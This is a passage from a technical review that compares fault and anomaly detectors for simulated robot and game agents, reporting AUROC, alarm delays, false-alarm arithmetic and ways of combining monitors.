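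The four live faults act on the engines or the physics. A stuck actuator repeats one action with a probability set by σ, while the log still records the policy's commands. Dynamics scaling multiplies every change in the state by 1 + 1.5σ and writes the result back into the simulator. At σ = 0.8 the factor is 2.2, so a fall in height from 1.00 to 0.98 becomes one from 1.00 to 0.956. Action-conditioned dynamics applies the same scaling only on steps when the policy commands the main engine. Gradual drift imitates wear by raising the factor from 1 to its full value over 200 steps. If the full value is 2.2, the factor is only 1.12 after 20 steps.

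| Fault | Single states | Single transitions | Longer patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Slightly wider spread | Sudden jumps | Jagged readings |
| Dropout | Zeros that clash with other readings | Readings vanish and return | Repeated jumps |
| Broken correlations | Odd combinations of ordinary values | Sudden jumps | No smooth motion |
| Regime switch | Shifted readings | One large jump at onset | Lasting shift in the averages |
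| Observation delay | None | Moves that do not fit the logged command | One jump back in time, then an ordinary path |
| Stuck actuator | Unfamiliar once the craft leaves its usual path | Errors when the held action differs from the command | Growing displacement |
| Dynamics scaling | Unfamiliar after some overshooting | Every change too large | Fast, overshooting motion |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Little at first | Errors only on main-engine commands | Scattered errors |
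| Gradual drift | Unfamiliar late in the flight | Errors that grow slowly | A slow trend |

Details of the simulator can make some edited faults easier to detect. Gymnasium records leg contact as 0 or 1, so sensor noise can produce readings, such as 0.3, that are impossible in clean data. Once the lander is resting on the pad, dropout mainly changes the leg flags, because the pad lies at position (0, 0) and the lander's position, speed and tilt readings are already close to zero.

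### Score drift and the matched-time comparison

Lyapunov divergence takes its name from the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast neighbouring paths of a system separate. For the current window of states yₜ, the detector finds the most similar clean window yⱼ and follows both for H steps. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

zₜ = (1/H) × Σₕ ln ( ‖yₜ₊ₕ − yⱼ₊ₕ‖ / ‖yₜ − yⱼ‖ ), for h from 1 to H

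If the windows start 0.1 apart and are 0.2 apart after one step and 0.4 apart after two, the score for H = 2 is (ln 2 + ln 4) / 2 ≈ 1.04.

Mittag and colleagues first compared each detector's scores before and after fault onset in the same flight. Lyapunov divergence averaged an AUROC of 0.90 over the nine faults, close to PEDM's 0.94. They then took flights with no faults and labelled every step from 166 onwards as faulty. Lyapunov divergence still scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.87). Its scores rise during a normal flight, so most of its apparent success came from comparing later steps with earlier ones.

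Five other detectors, including PEDM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the clean flights. Kernel density scored 0.38, so its clean scores tend to decrease later in the flight. A comparison within one flight would therefore make kernel density look worse than it is. A similar problem affects ordinary time-series benchmarks. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that anomalies in one widely used collection cluster near the end, so labelling the last point as anomalous often succeeds.

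The matched-time comparison removes this advantage by pairing every faulty flight with a clean twin that has the same random seed. The twin is the original recording for an edited fault, and a second flight without the fault for a live one. The AUROC compares the faulty flight's scores after onset with the twin's scores over the same steps. If the fault has no effect, the two sets of scores are identical and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however much the scores drift.

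On this comparison, Lyapunov divergence fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, while PEDM fell only to 0.87. Mittag and colleagues also define an adjusted score that subtracts the drift from the original figures, but they use it only to diagnose drift. The score is the original AUROC minus the clean-flight AUROC plus 0.5, which comes to 0.59 for Lyapunov divergence and about 0.76 for PEDM. It penalises PEDM too heavily because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so drift and a real fault can't both add their full effect.

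Even with matching, the AUROC calculation pools the scores from each flight, so it also compares a faulty score from step 200 with clean scores from step 450. In a full flight, only 334 of the 111,556 comparisons are between scores from the same step. Drift can therefore hide a small fault. For example, if a clean score rises steadily from 1 to 3 after onset and a fault adds 0.1 at every step, the pooled AUROC is only 0.55.

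The labels impose another limit, because they count every step after onset as faulty, even when the fault does nothing at that step. If a fault affects a fraction f of the steps and the other scores look clean, a detector that ranks every affected step above every clean one has an AUROC of

f + ½ (1 − f) = ½ + ½ f

When a fault occurs on a quarter of the steps, a detector can exceed 0.625 only if the fault has lasting effects, such as pushing the lander into unfamiliar states.

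### The best detector for each fault

For each fault, the table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC and the share of clean steps that detector would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.0% |
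| Broken correlations | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% |

Time-series features led on all three faults that make readings jump, although Mittag and colleagues had expected Mahalanobis distance to do well whenever a fault displaced the readings. A calculation shows why changes between readings are useful. Suppose a reading has a standard deviation of 1 over the flight but typically changes by only 0.02 from one step to the next. Noise with σ = 0.5 raises the standard deviation of single readings from 1 to 1.12, and a detector that used only their size would have an AUROC of 0.54. The same noise raises the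 standard deviation of the changes from 0.02 to 0.71, and a detector that used a single change would have an AUROC of 0.98.

A density model of states is well suited to detecting a regime switch because the switch moves all the readings at once. At σ = 0.8, each reading shifts by 1.6 standard deviations, which would give a combined shift of 4.5 standard deviations if the readings were independent. The kernel density detector raised an alarm as soon as the fault began.

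PEDM also did well on the five faults where another detector came first, since its overall average of 0.874 implies an average of about 0.95 on them. Kernel density was more specialised, since its overall average of 0.730 implies only about 0.66 on the seven faults where it did not come first.

CUSUM did worse on gradual drift than Mittag and colleagues had expected, since they thought drift would suit a method that accumulates evidence. Its average over all nine faults was 0.495, no better than chance. One likely reason is that it accumulates the readings' deviations from their overall averages, which stay large for long periods even in a normal flight. A cumulative sum of PEDM's errors might do better because those errors depend less on where the lander is.

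### Why kernel density wins on a stuck actuator

Kernel density detects the actuator fault through its effect on the lander's states. Repeating the wrong engine action takes the lander off its usual path and into states that are rare in the clean data. The detector uses neither commands nor transitions, so it has no information about the actuator itself. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating such a detection as a diagnosis.

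PEDM receives more direct evidence, but not on every step. Suppose the engine repeats its held action on 80% of steps, and that action differs from the commanded one on 80% of those steps. The fault then disturbs 64% of transitions, so by the formula above, detecting them perfectly would give an AUROC of 0.82. On the remaining steps, PEDM's scores return to normal, while kernel density scores can stay high because the lander is still in the wrong place.

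The faulty lander and its twin may also be in different phases of flight. If a stuck engine keeps one in the air after the other has landed, the comparison partly measures the difference between flying and resting. Kernel density's scores on clean flights tend to decrease later in the flight, so a lander that took longer to come down could score higher than its twin without reaching an unfamiliar state.

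This probably isn't the whole explanation. Mahalanobis distance's clean scores drift upwards, so delaying the landing should tend to lower its scores relative to the twin's, yet it still reached 0.889 on the same fault. That suggests the stuck engine pushed the lander into unusual states.

### The two faults that no detector handled well

Observation delay in LunarLander is like the late readings on the ring, so detectors that use only states have little evidence of it. Time-series features scored 0.533. PEDM scored higher, at 0.697, because it uses the commands, but a delayed move conflicts with the logged command only if the policy has changed its command during the delay. If the policy has chosen "do nothing" for ten steps in a row, the delayed move fits the current command almost as well as the correct move would.

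Mittag and colleagues call action-conditioned dynamics the hardest test for detectors that take actions as input. PEDM scored 0.636 but may still have caught the affected transitions. A detector that caught every one would get the same score if the fault had no lasting effects and the policy commanded the main engine on 27% of steps. In their later study of several environments, they excluded this fault on LunarLander because the triggering action occurred on less than 20% or more than 80% of steps in clean flights. They also changed the fault to shrink the movements instead of enlarging them.

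A tester would have to score the main-engine steps separately to judge PEDM fairly on this fault. An operator would still have a problem, because PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights with this fault.

### Good ranking, late alarms

The table compares the eight detectors by their averages over the nine faults. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones | Delay in steps |
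|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM has the highest AUROC and the longest delay. Even on the fault it detected fastest, it took an average of 115 steps to raise an alarm. On dynamics scaling, it had the highest AUROC of any detector but took 297 steps, while the detector using time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27.

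Mittag and colleagues trace the delay to PEDM's threshold. Most of the detectors raise an alarm when a score exceeds a high percentile of the clean scores. For PEDM, they used the highest score in a set of clean validation data, so a single step sets the threshold. If clean scores usually lie between 1 and 2 but one hard touchdown scores 10, a fault that raises every score to between 3 and 4 gives an almost perfect AUROC but never triggers an alarm. Touchdowns are a plausible source of such extremes because they are hard to predict.

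The later study supports this explanation. In it, Mittag and colleagues set the thresholds for both PEDM and time-series features at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and each raised false alarms on about 5% of clean steps. PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, against 38.9 for time-series features. The threshold may not explain the whole drop from 272 steps, because the faults and environments were partly different. But all four faults behind the 12.5-step average were also in the LunarLander test, where PEDM's average delay was never below 115 steps.

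It is hard to tell from the original delays which detector would serve an operator best, because the thresholds allow different numbers of false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, shorter than any average in the table. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which lengthens the wait, but some early alarms may still be unrelated to the fault.

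Two of the fastest alarms came from scores that did not separate faulty flights from clean ones. On observation delay, time-series features raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, with an AUROC of only 0.533. On action-conditioned dynamics, CUSUM was the fastest at 146 steps, with an AUROC of 0.470. Both scores would have crossed the same thresholds at about the same time without a fault.

A better threshold would not remove PEDM's false alarms on the harder faults. On gradual drift, PEDM would have to flag almost half of all clean steps to catch 95% of faulty ones. But an operator needs only one alarm soon after a fault begins to hand over control, so a threshold that catches a tenth of the faulty steps could be useful if it produced very few false alarms.

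### How much depends on severity and the policy

The main comparison uses one severity per fault, and a different choice could change which faults look hard. Mittag and colleagues varied the strength of dynamics scaling and scored each version with PEDM:

| Severity σ | Changes multiplied by | AUROC | Clean steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
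| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

The figures at σ = 0.8, which more than doubles every movement of the craft, match those in the main comparison. At σ = 0.1, PEDM does worse than it did on action-conditioned dynamics. So the results do not establish that dynamics scaling is inherently easier to detect than a fault limited to one engine command, or that sensor noise is easier to detect than either.

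The sweep also explains much of the result for gradual drift, which climbs to the same factor over 200 steps and stays there for the remaining 134. Averaging PEDM's AUROC over the strengths the fault passes through gives about 0.84, close to the observed 0.869. Gradual drift seems to be harder to detect than sudden scaling mainly because the fault is weak for much of the flight.

All of these figures come from one policy in one environment, with only 20 flights per fault. Resampling the flights can show how much the results vary from flight to flight, but not how they would change with another policy. A policy that hovered longer or used its engines differently would produce different clean data and different traces of the same fault.

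Mittag and colleagues later tested PEDM on LunarLander with ten policies and found an AUROC of 0.790 on dynamics scaling, averaged over five strengths. This is lower than the original 0.927, but the five strengths in the original sweep also average 0.79. The two sets of strengths differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but the lower figure gives no reason to think the first policy was unusually easy to monitor. On observation delay, PEDM scored 0.733 with the ten policies, compared with 0.697 with one.

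## Fifteen detectors in six environments

To test how well the LunarLander results generalize, Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies per environment. Their own new detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), had the highest average AUROC. However, a control experiment showed no benefit from ACTI's main innovation, a model that predicts backwards in time, and they recommended a version without it.

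### Predicting forwards and backwards

Transition monitors have long had trouble telling whether a large prediction error comes from a fault or from a step that was always hard to predict. ACTI tries to solve this with two small neural networks, both fitted to clean transitions. The forward model takes the current state and the action and predicts the change to the next state. The reverse model takes the next state and the same action and predicts the step back. If a touchdown is hard to predict in both directions, comparing the two models should cancel out the shared difficulty.

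The idea behind ACTI comes from statistical physics, where physicists compare a process with its time reverse to measure how irreversible it is. Mittag and colleagues do not claim that ACTI measures irreversibility in the physical sense.

Each model's errors on clean data are treated as Gaussian with mean 0, which turns any new error into a log-likelihood. The contrast between the two models at step t is

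iₜ = ln q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − ln q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

where q_f is the forward likelihood and q_r the reverse one. ACTI then measures how far the contrast lies from its usual value at that time step:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from 20 clean episodes held out from both networks. The absolute value matters because a fault can raise or lower the contrast. In a test on the video game Breakout, this distance had an AUROC of 0.922, while the contrast itself scored 0.491 and its negative scored 0.548. The final score is the average of zₜ over the last 20 steps.

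For example, suppose the monitor reads only the lander's vertical velocity, which is −1.00 when the policy fires the main engine. The standard deviation of the clean errors is 0.1 for the forward model and 0.2 for the reverse model. At this point in a clean flight, the contrast has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The table compares a healthy engine with one that fails to fire.

| | Engine fires | Engine fails |
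|---|---|---|
| Next velocity | −0.75 | −1.05 |
| Change: predicted, observed | +0.20, +0.25 | +0.20, −0.05 |
| Forward log-likelihood | 1.26 | −1.74 |
| Step back: predicted, observed | −0.20, −0.25 | −0.15, +0.05 |
| Reverse log-likelihood | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | −1.93 |
| Calibrated score zₜ | 0.10 | 2.63 |

If the clean contrasts are independent and Gaussian, the average score is about 0.80, and 95% of 20-step averages lie below about 1.02. Each failed step raises a 20-step average by only about 0.09, so an average that starts at 0.80 crosses the 1.02 threshold on the third failed step.

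### Safeguards against flattering results

The six environments are LunarLander, Acrobot (a swinging arm), three simulated bodies that have to move (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a miniature version of Breakout. Each body has between 17 and 45 readings. In Breakout, a fixed random projection compresses the last four screens, 1,600 black-or-white pixels in all, into 128 numbers.

Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies per environment and kept all of them, regardless of performance. Each policy had its own clean data: 30 episodes to fit the detectors, 20 for the time-step averages, 20 to set thresholds and 20 for testing. In the statistical tests, each policy counts as one observation, because episodes from the same policy share its behavior and its fitted detectors.

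A tester who has seen the results could choose fault strengths that favour a particular detector. To prevent this, Mittag and colleagues fixed the strengths before running any detector. For each of the 54 combinations of nine faults and six environments, they measured the fault's effect directly, for example by how far the recorded states moved from those of a clean twin. They then chose five strengths that produced roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect.

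Mittag and colleagues excluded a combination of fault and environment if stronger settings had weaker effects, if they could not find five distinct strengths, if the simulation became unstable, or if the action that triggers the fault was too rare or too common. Thirty-nine combinations passed, but only four faults passed in every environment: sensor noise, dropout, regime switch and the stuck actuator. The original plan required at least six, but they lowered the minimum to four after seeing which faults qualified and before running any detector.

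They also named three comparisons in advance, with PEDM, STI and ACTI-Forward. STI is a version of ACTI that does not read actions. ACTI-Forward has the same forward network, calibration and smoothing as ACTI but no reverse model. It served as a control and is not one of the fifteen detectors.

These precautions greatly reduced the measured benefit of reading actions. In a pilot that used a single policy and compared scores within the same episode, reading actions appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies and matched-time comparisons, the gain was 0.010.

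### The averages

The table gives the matched-time AUROC for eight of the detectors, averaged over the four common faults and five strengths. Forward error is the prediction error of a single network that takes the state and action as input.

| Detector | Lunar-Lander | Acrobot | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
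| STI (no actions) | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.949 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
| Forward error | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| Time-series features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.898 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
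| Kernel density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

ACTI scores 0.041 higher than PEDM on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.037 to 0.044. Its lead is 0.104 on Breakout but only 0.007 on Humanoid. The lead also depends on the strength of the fault. At the weakest setting, ACTI scores 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780, but at the stronger settings the transition monitors all have similar scores.

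To catch 95% of faulty steps, ACTI would have to flag 12.8% of clean ones, compared with 22.0% for PEDM and 38.5% for Mahalanobis distance. ACTI and PEDM, the two best detectors in this comparison, raised their first alarms after an average of 11.1 and 12.5 steps, a difference that could be due to chance.

PEDM's narrow lead over DEXTER comes almost entirely from Acrobot. Both average 0.920 over the other five environments. In the earlier paper *DEEDEE*, DEXTER beat PEDM in 38 of 44 tests, but more than half of those used correlated noise. Mittag and colleagues used independent noise, which gives a one-step predictor like PEDM more to detect.

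### What produced the lead

Mittag and colleagues changed one part of ACTI at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging 20 scores instead of using one | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Reading actions | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Calibrating each time step separately | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Adding the reverse model | −0.002 | +2.2 |

The figures for averaging and calibration come from the middle fault strength, and the other two come from all five, so they cannot simply be added up.

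Averaging had by far the largest effect on AUROC, raising it from 0.929 to 0.969. But an engineer could average the scores of any detector. PEDM had neither the 20-step average nor the time-step calibration in this comparison, and Mittag and colleagues did not test a version of it with both. Much of ACTI's lead may therefore come from how it processes its scores rather than from a better model of the transitions.

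Calibrating each time step separately mattered more for delay. When each step has its own average and spread, a small deviation can stand out in the quiet phases of a flight, even if touchdowns vary widely.

The benefit of reading actions varied between environments. ACTI beat STI by 0.024 on Ant and 0.015 on Acrobot, but by only 0.001 on LunarLander and Breakout. Only 5% of actions in the discrete environments were random, so the state usually determined the action. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger benefit for policies whose actions vary more, but have not tested this.

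### Why the reverse model did not help

The difference of 0.002 in AUROC between ACTI and ACTI-Forward could be due to chance. ACTI-Forward raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner and had an AUPRC 0.004 higher, and both of these differences were significant. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects what share of the flagged steps are faulty as the threshold varies.) A version that used only the reverse model did about as well as ACTI. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, while noting that a non-significant difference does not prove it equivalent to ACTI.

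They suggest two explanations. Time-step calibration may already remove much of the difficulty the reverse model was meant to cancel. The two models also learn from the same transitions with the same action labels, so their errors may be too similar for the second to add much.

Bayes' rule points to a deeper problem. If both models were exact, the contrast would reduce to

ln P(s' | s, a) − ln P(s | s', a) = ln P(s' | a) − ln P(s | a)

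On the right, P(s | a) is how common state s is among the clean states in which the agent takes action a, and P(s' | a) is how common s' is among the states that follow. The probability of moving from s to s' cancels out, so a perfect version of ACTI's contrast would be a kind of state monitor.

In the ring, all cells are equally common, so the exact contrast is zero for every move, whether the agent moves as commanded or slips. The contrast could therefore never detect late readings, although the forward model alone provides 0.51 nats of evidence per step.

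ACTI's fitted models are approximate, and their mismatches can leave some information about the move. The choice of faults may also have hidden the problem, because sensor noise, dropout and regime switches all produce unusual readings that even the exact contrast could detect. A better test would use faults that leave each state looking normal, but the published breakdown for such faults omits ACTI-Forward.

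### Faults that reverse the ranking

The main averages exclude fifteen combinations of fault and environment that qualified individually. ACTI or one of its close variants had the highest AUROC in ten of them. The table shows six of the fifteen, including several where the ranking changed sharply.

| Fault and environment | Mahalanobis | Time-series features | DEXTER+C | PEDM | STI | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
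| Delayed observations, LunarLander | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.570 | 0.733 | 0.517 | about 0.68 |
| Delayed observations, Breakout | 0.482 | 0.515 | 0.720 | 0.540 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics, Breakout | 0.419 | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics, Acrobot | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.541 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.630 |
| Gradual drift, LunarLander | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.724 |
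| Gradual drift, Breakout | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.744 | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.808 |

On LunarLander with delayed observations, the state monitors scored close to chance, with 0.509 for kernel density and 0.507 for the autoencoder. STI models transitions and averages over 20 steps, but it does not read actions and scored barely higher. PEDM and forward error, which do read actions, reached 0.733 and 0.688. ACTI, which also reads actions, scored about 0.16 higher than STI on this fault, although the average effect of reading actions was only 0.010.

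ACTI did worse than PEDM here even though ACTI pools 20 steps of evidence. Its reverse model may have cancelled part of the evidence from the movement, but the two detectors also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

On Breakout, the same fault gave a different ranking. DEXTER+C, which does not use actions as input, was the best of the fifteen, and PEDM was close to chance. Mittag and colleagues do not explain the reversal. PEDM may have scored low because the command moves only the paddle, which covers a few of the 1,600 pixels. The random projection mixes those pixels with all the others, so a move that contradicts the command may be hard to detect.

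Time-step calibration may have helped STI and ACTI detect delayed screens on Breakout, because a screen from up to ten steps earlier may not match what is usual at the current step. This would work only if games follow a similar course. Calibration also cannot explain DEXTER+C's score, because DEXTER+C does not use it.

The results are just as uneven for the action-conditioned dynamics fault, which shrinks movements only on steps where the action meets a condition, such as being a particular command. The fault was designed to favor detectors that use actions, but STI, which doesn't use them, scored 0.897 on Breakout, while PEDM, which does, scored 0.600.

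Averaging over time is a likely reason. If a fault affects a quarter of the steps and has no lasting effects, a detector that scores each step separately cannot exceed 0.625. But a 20-step window contains about five affected steps, so a smoothed score can stay high between those steps. Consistent with this explanation, plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.419, while a version that covers states and actions and uses ACTI's calibration and smoothing scored 0.764.

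Even with smoothing, all fifteen detectors scored 0.645 or below on the same fault in Acrobot. The effect of a pause or a reduced movement depends on the machine, so the same fault can leave very different evidence in different environments.

Under gradual drift, the ranking of the detectors also depends on the environment. PEDM led on LunarLander, only slightly ahead of ACTI, but on Breakout it came well behind time-series features and even behind Mahalanobis distance. An engineer who chose a detector by its average performance over the six environments could easily pick a poor one for a particular machine and fault.

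### Computing cost

The table shows the median time each detector took to fit and to score one transition across the six environments.

| Detector | Fitting time | Microseconds per transition |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.003 s | 0.04 |
| Forward error | 3.8 s | 0.6 |
| ACTI | 7.3 s | 1.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 17 s | 2.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.7 s | 14 |
| Kernel density | 0.8 s | 38 |
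| PEDM | 44 s | 222 |
| DEXTER | 16 min | 18,439 |

ACTI scored transitions about 127 times as fast as PEDM and had about a ninth as many parameters. It runs two small networks once per transition, while PEDM draws and compares many samples. ACTI-Forward should be faster still because it needs only one network, but Mittag and colleagues did not report its scoring time.

The difference in speed between ACTI and PEDM may not matter on many machines. A controller that runs 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds per step, and PEDM would use about 1% of that. DEXTER would use 92% at its median time, and on Breakout it took about 117,000 microseconds per transition, which is far too slow for such a controller.

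Mittag and colleagues measured these times on saved episodes, dividing the time for a whole episode by its number of steps. A live monitor receives transitions one at a time, which often makes neural networks less efficient. The fast detectors could therefore take longer in practice, but DEXTER's feature extraction is so slow that its rank is unlikely to change. *DEEDEE* also reports that DEXTER took longer to fit than PEDM, but by a factor of five rather than 22.

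### How far the results carry over

The main averages cover only 24 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment. Three of the four common faults are edits to recorded observations, and only the stuck actuator changed how the machine behaved. ACTI's 0.958 therefore mostly reflects its ability to detect corrupted recordings, and is weak evidence of how well it detects altered gravity or a worn joint.

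Fixing fault strengths in advance made the comparison fairer, but it also removed some of the hardest cases. Delayed observations and action-conditioned dynamics each failed to qualify in four of the six environments. Including them might have lowered every detector's average. The five strengths also came from a single pilot policy, so the same strength may have had a larger or smaller effect on the ten policies tested.

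All six environments are simulated, and every fault starts at a known time, either abruptly or, for gradual drift, as a ramp. No test combines two faults. In Breakout, even the live changes to the dynamics alter the agent's observations rather than the full game state.

Time-step calibration also requires episodes to follow a similar schedule. Suppose all 20 calibration flights have landed by step 300, after which the contrast has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A flight released from higher up might land normally at step 330 with a contrast 3 units away from the usual value. Its score for that step would be 30, which raises the 20-step average by 1.5 and could easily cause a false alarm. For a warehouse robot that works all day, step 330 has no particular meaning. An engineer might instead calibrate by the phase of the task, such as whether the robot is carrying a load, but the study did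 not test this.

Even with well-aligned episodes, 20 flights give only a rough estimate of the usual spread at each step. If the contrasts are Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 16%.

Mittag and colleagues developed the benchmark, the fault injectors and ACTI, and wrote their own implementation of DEXTER. They published a control that undercut their own main idea, which makes deliberate favouritism less of a worry but does not rule out unintended advantages, such as better settings for a detector they knew well. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. Mittag and colleagues warn that developers could now tune new detectors to the published faults, and recommend testing on kinds of fault that developers have not seen.

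## Combining monitors and setting the alarm

No detector in either comparison performed best on every fault, so an engineer might run several at once. Each extra monitor can catch faults the others miss, but it also adds false alarms.

### How false alarms add up

In their study of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues measured alarms on 4.2% to 5.1% of clean steps. At 5%, a clean 500-step flight contains about 25 alarmed steps. If three such monitors make independent errors and any one can raise the alarm, the share of alarmed steps rises to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, or about 71 per flight. To keep the total near 5%, each monitor has to stay near 1.7%. With each monitor at 5%, the total stays at 5% if the three always err together, and it cannot exceed 15% however their errors are related.

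The alarm rate per step does not determine how many flights an operator has to interrupt. A 5% rate could mean a few brief alarms in every flight, or one flight in 20 with an alarm from start to finish.

Few operators would tolerate 25 alarmed steps per flight. A limit of one alarmed step per 100 flights would require a per-step rate of 1 in 50,000, or 0.00002. Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds on 20 clean episodes, which is 10,000 steps for the lander. Even if those steps were independent and none crossed the threshold, the true rate could be as high as 0.0003 (the upper 95% confidence limit), 15 times the target. Successive steps are correlated, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

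Counting whole flights avoids the problem of correlated steps, but even if none of the 20 flights has an alarm, the chance of a false alarm on the next flight could be as high as 14%. An engineer would need 299 alarm-free flights to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 100 has a false alarm.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step and whole-run alarm thresholds for a monitor of robot arms. The step-by-step version set a separate limit for each moment of a run. A successful run has many chances to cross such a limit, so controlling the false-alarm rate at each moment does not control it over the whole run. The whole-run version based its limits on the largest deviation in each successful run. With OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, whole-run limits raised balanced accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74. Balanced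 accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. The first alarm on failed runs came later, on average 45% of the way through instead of 15%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

### Ways to combine scores

Scores from different monitors have different scales, so an engineer first standardises them by subtracting the clean average and dividing by the clean standard deviation, ideally for each time step separately. The engineer can then:

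- take the maximum, which amounts to raising an alarm when any monitor does;
- add the standardised scores;
- turn each score into a p-value, the chance of a clean score at least as high, and combine them by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p;
- require every monitor to exceed its own threshold.

The best of these rules depends on how many monitors react to the fault. Suppose three monitors have independent Gaussian scores, and each rule raises an alarm on 5% of clean steps. One fault raises a single monitor's score by three standard deviations, and another raises all three scores by 1.5 each. The table shows the share of faulty steps that each rule flags.

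| Rule | One score rises by 3 | All three rise by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 82% | 61% |
| Sum | 53% | 83% |
| Fisher's method | 76% | 80% |
| All three must agree | 14% | 68% |

The maximum works well for a fault that only one monitor can detect, and the sum works well for a fault that slightly affects every monitor. Fisher's method is a good compromise. Requiring agreement does badly on the first fault because the scores of two of the three monitors stay normal. Combining monitors can also detect fewer faulty steps than using the right one alone. If the engineer had known which monitor would react to the first fault, that monitor alone would have flagged 91% of the faulty steps at the same false-alarm rate.

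A learned combiner uses labelled faults to estimate how reliable each monitor is. If trained only on the first fault, it would learn to ignore two of the monitors. It would then flag 91% of steps with that fault but only 44% of steps with the second, and it would miss a fault that raised only one of the ignored scores.

Labelled faults are also scarce on real machines. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained each monitor for a physical robot on at most 11 failures for one task and 14 for another. Among the monitors whose design was fixed in advance, the best had an AUROC of 0.84, but its 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00.

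Real monitors' scores are rarely independent, so the textbook thresholds for the sum and for Fisher's method can allow too many false alarms. An engineer can avoid this by computing the combined score on clean flights and setting the threshold from its highest value in each flight. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm within 1% per flight takes 99 clean flights if the threshold is the highest combined score, compared with 299 if three monitors each use their own highest score.

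### Adding a state-action score to ACTI

Mittag and colleagues tested a hybrid monitor, ACTI+O, which gives equal weight to the calibrated ACTI and occupancy scores. Their occupancy score is the Mahalanobis distance of the current state-action pair from the clean pairs, and is meant to catch unfamiliar situations that transition monitors miss.

On average, the hybrid did no better than ACTI. Its AUROC was 0.001 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.003 lower to no difference, and its alarms came 4.7 steps later. The occupancy score alone averaged 0.862 and ranked tenth of the fifteen detectors.

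The average obscures the hybrid's gain on Acrobot, where it scored 0.966 against ACTI's 0.951. On the other five environments, the hybrid was between 0.002 and 0.010 behind. It did slightly better than ACTI on delayed observations in Breakout (0.697 against 0.680) but worse on dynamics scaling in LunarLander (0.784 against 0.805).

Equal weighting may explain part of this. If only one of two independent standardised scores reacts to a fault, averaging them reduces a shift of three standard deviations to 2.1. Mittag and colleagues did not test the maximum or any other rule for combining the two scores. The choice of faults probably matters too. None of the nine faults puts the agent in an unfamiliar place under unchanged physics, which is the case the occupancy score was designed for. The result is good evidence against adding the occupancy score by default, but it does not show that the score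 is useless in that case.

### "Either" or "both": tests on robots

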